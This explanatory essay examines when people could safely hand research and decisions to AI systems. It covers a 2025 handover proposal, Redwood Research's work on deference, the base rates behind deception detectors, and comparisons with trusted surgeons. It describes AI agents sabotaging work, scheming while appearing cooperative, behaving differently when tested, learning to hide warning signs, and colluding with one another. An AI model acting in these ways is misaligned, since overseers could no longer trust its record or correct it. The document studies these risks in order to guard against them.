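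One safety researcher responded in 2025 with a detailed proposal for handing this work to AI. He imagined AI agents that complete 10,000 four-hour research tasks every day, or about 20 years of full-time human work. A person might still have to press a button to approve the results, but could not keep up with them and would not notice sabotage. He therefore accepts that human approval will become a formality, and looks for some other reason to trust the agents.

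It sets two conditions for a safe handover. The agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the job requires, and they must be more trustworthy. They do not have to be perfect, because the standard is human researchers, who also make mistakes, leak secrets and look for their colleagues' approval.

Developers could measure the capability of AI agents roughly as employers assess workers, by talking to them and watching them work. A new model has no long track record, but developers can partly make up for this. For example, they could remove all AI safety research from 2024 and 2025 from a model's training data and see whether it makes the same discoveries. Such tests would be expensive, so a developer could run only a few.

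Trust is harder to establish because the real task may take the equivalent of years, far longer than any test. The proposal tries to close this gap in small steps. After people have tested the agents on tasks like those at the start of the job, the agents test one another on slightly harder ones, correct any faults they find, and move on to harder tasks. Small errors could build up from step to step, or they could shrink, as a ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom after a gentle push. The researcher did not know which would happen, but argued that capable agents could investigate this as well as people.

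All of this assumes the agents are not pretending to be safe at the start. The researcher agreed that preventing this was the main problem left for people to solve. Critics asked what developers would do if they caught a model planning to deceive them. Training the model until the warning signs disappeared might only teach it to hide them.

A better option, suggested in the same discussion, is to keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide which models to discard. Suppose a detector catches 90% of hostile models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 10% of a developer's models are hostile, only about 1% of those that pass will be hostile. But if 90% are hostile, about half of those that pass will be. The detector helps in both cases, but the developer cannot judge how likely a passing model is to be hostile without some idea of how often its methods produce hostile models.

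### Deferring one task at a time

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes full deference as AI systems doing nearly all the work of building their successors, managing risks and making strategic decisions, with people unable to stop them if they turned out to be hostile. Doing this in a hurry would be hugely risky, so the essay strongly recommends gaining more time. If that isn't possible, it suggests deferring to systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, because weaker systems are easier to oversee and less likely to be hostile.

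The author's main hope in the essay is that systems that start out good enough will make the next ones better. Because nobody could check their work on making later systems trustworthy, they would need good judgment even on confusing questions where they get no feedback. If the systems do start out good enough, the author tentatively gives them a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers.

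That figure depends on the essay's explicit assumption that somebody has separately dealt with scheming, which means secretly working against people while appearing to cooperate. The essay mostly leaves that problem aside. It assumes the same about models that behave differently because they know they are being tested. These are the two main reasons a good record might mislead the ministry, so the estimate describes how a handover might go if the record is reliable, without providing evidence that it is.

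Redwood Research also describes deference on some tasks but not others, and expects this to matter well before full deference does. This partial deference is the most useful kind for the ministry. Vaccine deliveries produce thousands of results within days, and a failed delivery does limited harm, so the ministry could soon let the system schedule them without reviewing each one. New vaccine formulas produce few results, the important ones take years to arrive, and one failure could be disastrous. A perfect record with deliveries should therefore not make the ministry more willing to accept a new formula unchecked.

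The ministry would have to draw the boundaries carefully, because small decisions can add up, as they did with the 101 research grants. It would also have to resist pressure to extend them. Every month of good deliveries will make the officials who insist on a five-year vaccine trial look more obstructive, even though the deliveries are not evidence about whether the trial is necessary.

### Why people trust doctors and engineers

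The comparison with human experts is less favourable to AI than it first appears, because patients rely on more than an expert's record. A newly qualified surgeon has almost no record, but her patients trust her because other surgeons taught and examined her before she was licensed. If she is negligent, a patient can sue her and a medical board can revoke her licence. Her colleagues also see her work every day, and any of them can read her notes and point out that she chose the wrong operation.

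A patient may be unable to check a surgeon's recommendation, but other surgeons can check it quite well, and the patient can rely on their judgment. Nobody may be able to check a superhuman plan, and then the ministry has no other experts to rely on.

Some of these supports could carry over to AI. Regulators can require clinical trials of medical software, and courts can make developers pay for harm. The threat of a lawsuit gives a developer a strong reason to test its system, but restrains a hostile system only if that system cares what happens to its developer. The 2025 handover proposal suggests giving AI agents incentives of their own, such as payment for exposing one another's misconduct. That might work if the agents want different things and cannot make deals with each other, but it is untested on agents as capable as those the proposal describes.

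Rivals are the hardest support to replace. Human rivals can judge an AI adviser only while they keep practising the skill themselves, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) warns that AI is now doing the work that keeps people in practice. Other AI systems can act as rivals, and AI critics and debaters already do so with some success, but they may miss the same errors as the adviser.

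It also matters how many people rely on the same adviser. Suppose one surgeon in a thousand is secretly malicious, and a thousand hospitals each employ one surgeon. On average, one hospital has a malicious surgeon, and the other 999 can notice that its patients are dying. If all thousand hospitals instead use the same AI adviser, and it has a one in a thousand chance of being hostile, the expected number of affected hospitals is still one. But either none of them is affected or all of them are, and if all are, no unaffected hospital is left for comparison.

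People also start with a fair idea of how rare malicious surgeons are, because they have long experience of surgeons and of people in general. That starting estimate matters because years of routine operations would barely change it if a malicious surgeon would have performed them just as well. Nobody has a comparable estimate for superhuman AI systems, and the ministry will not get one by counting successful vaccine deliveries.
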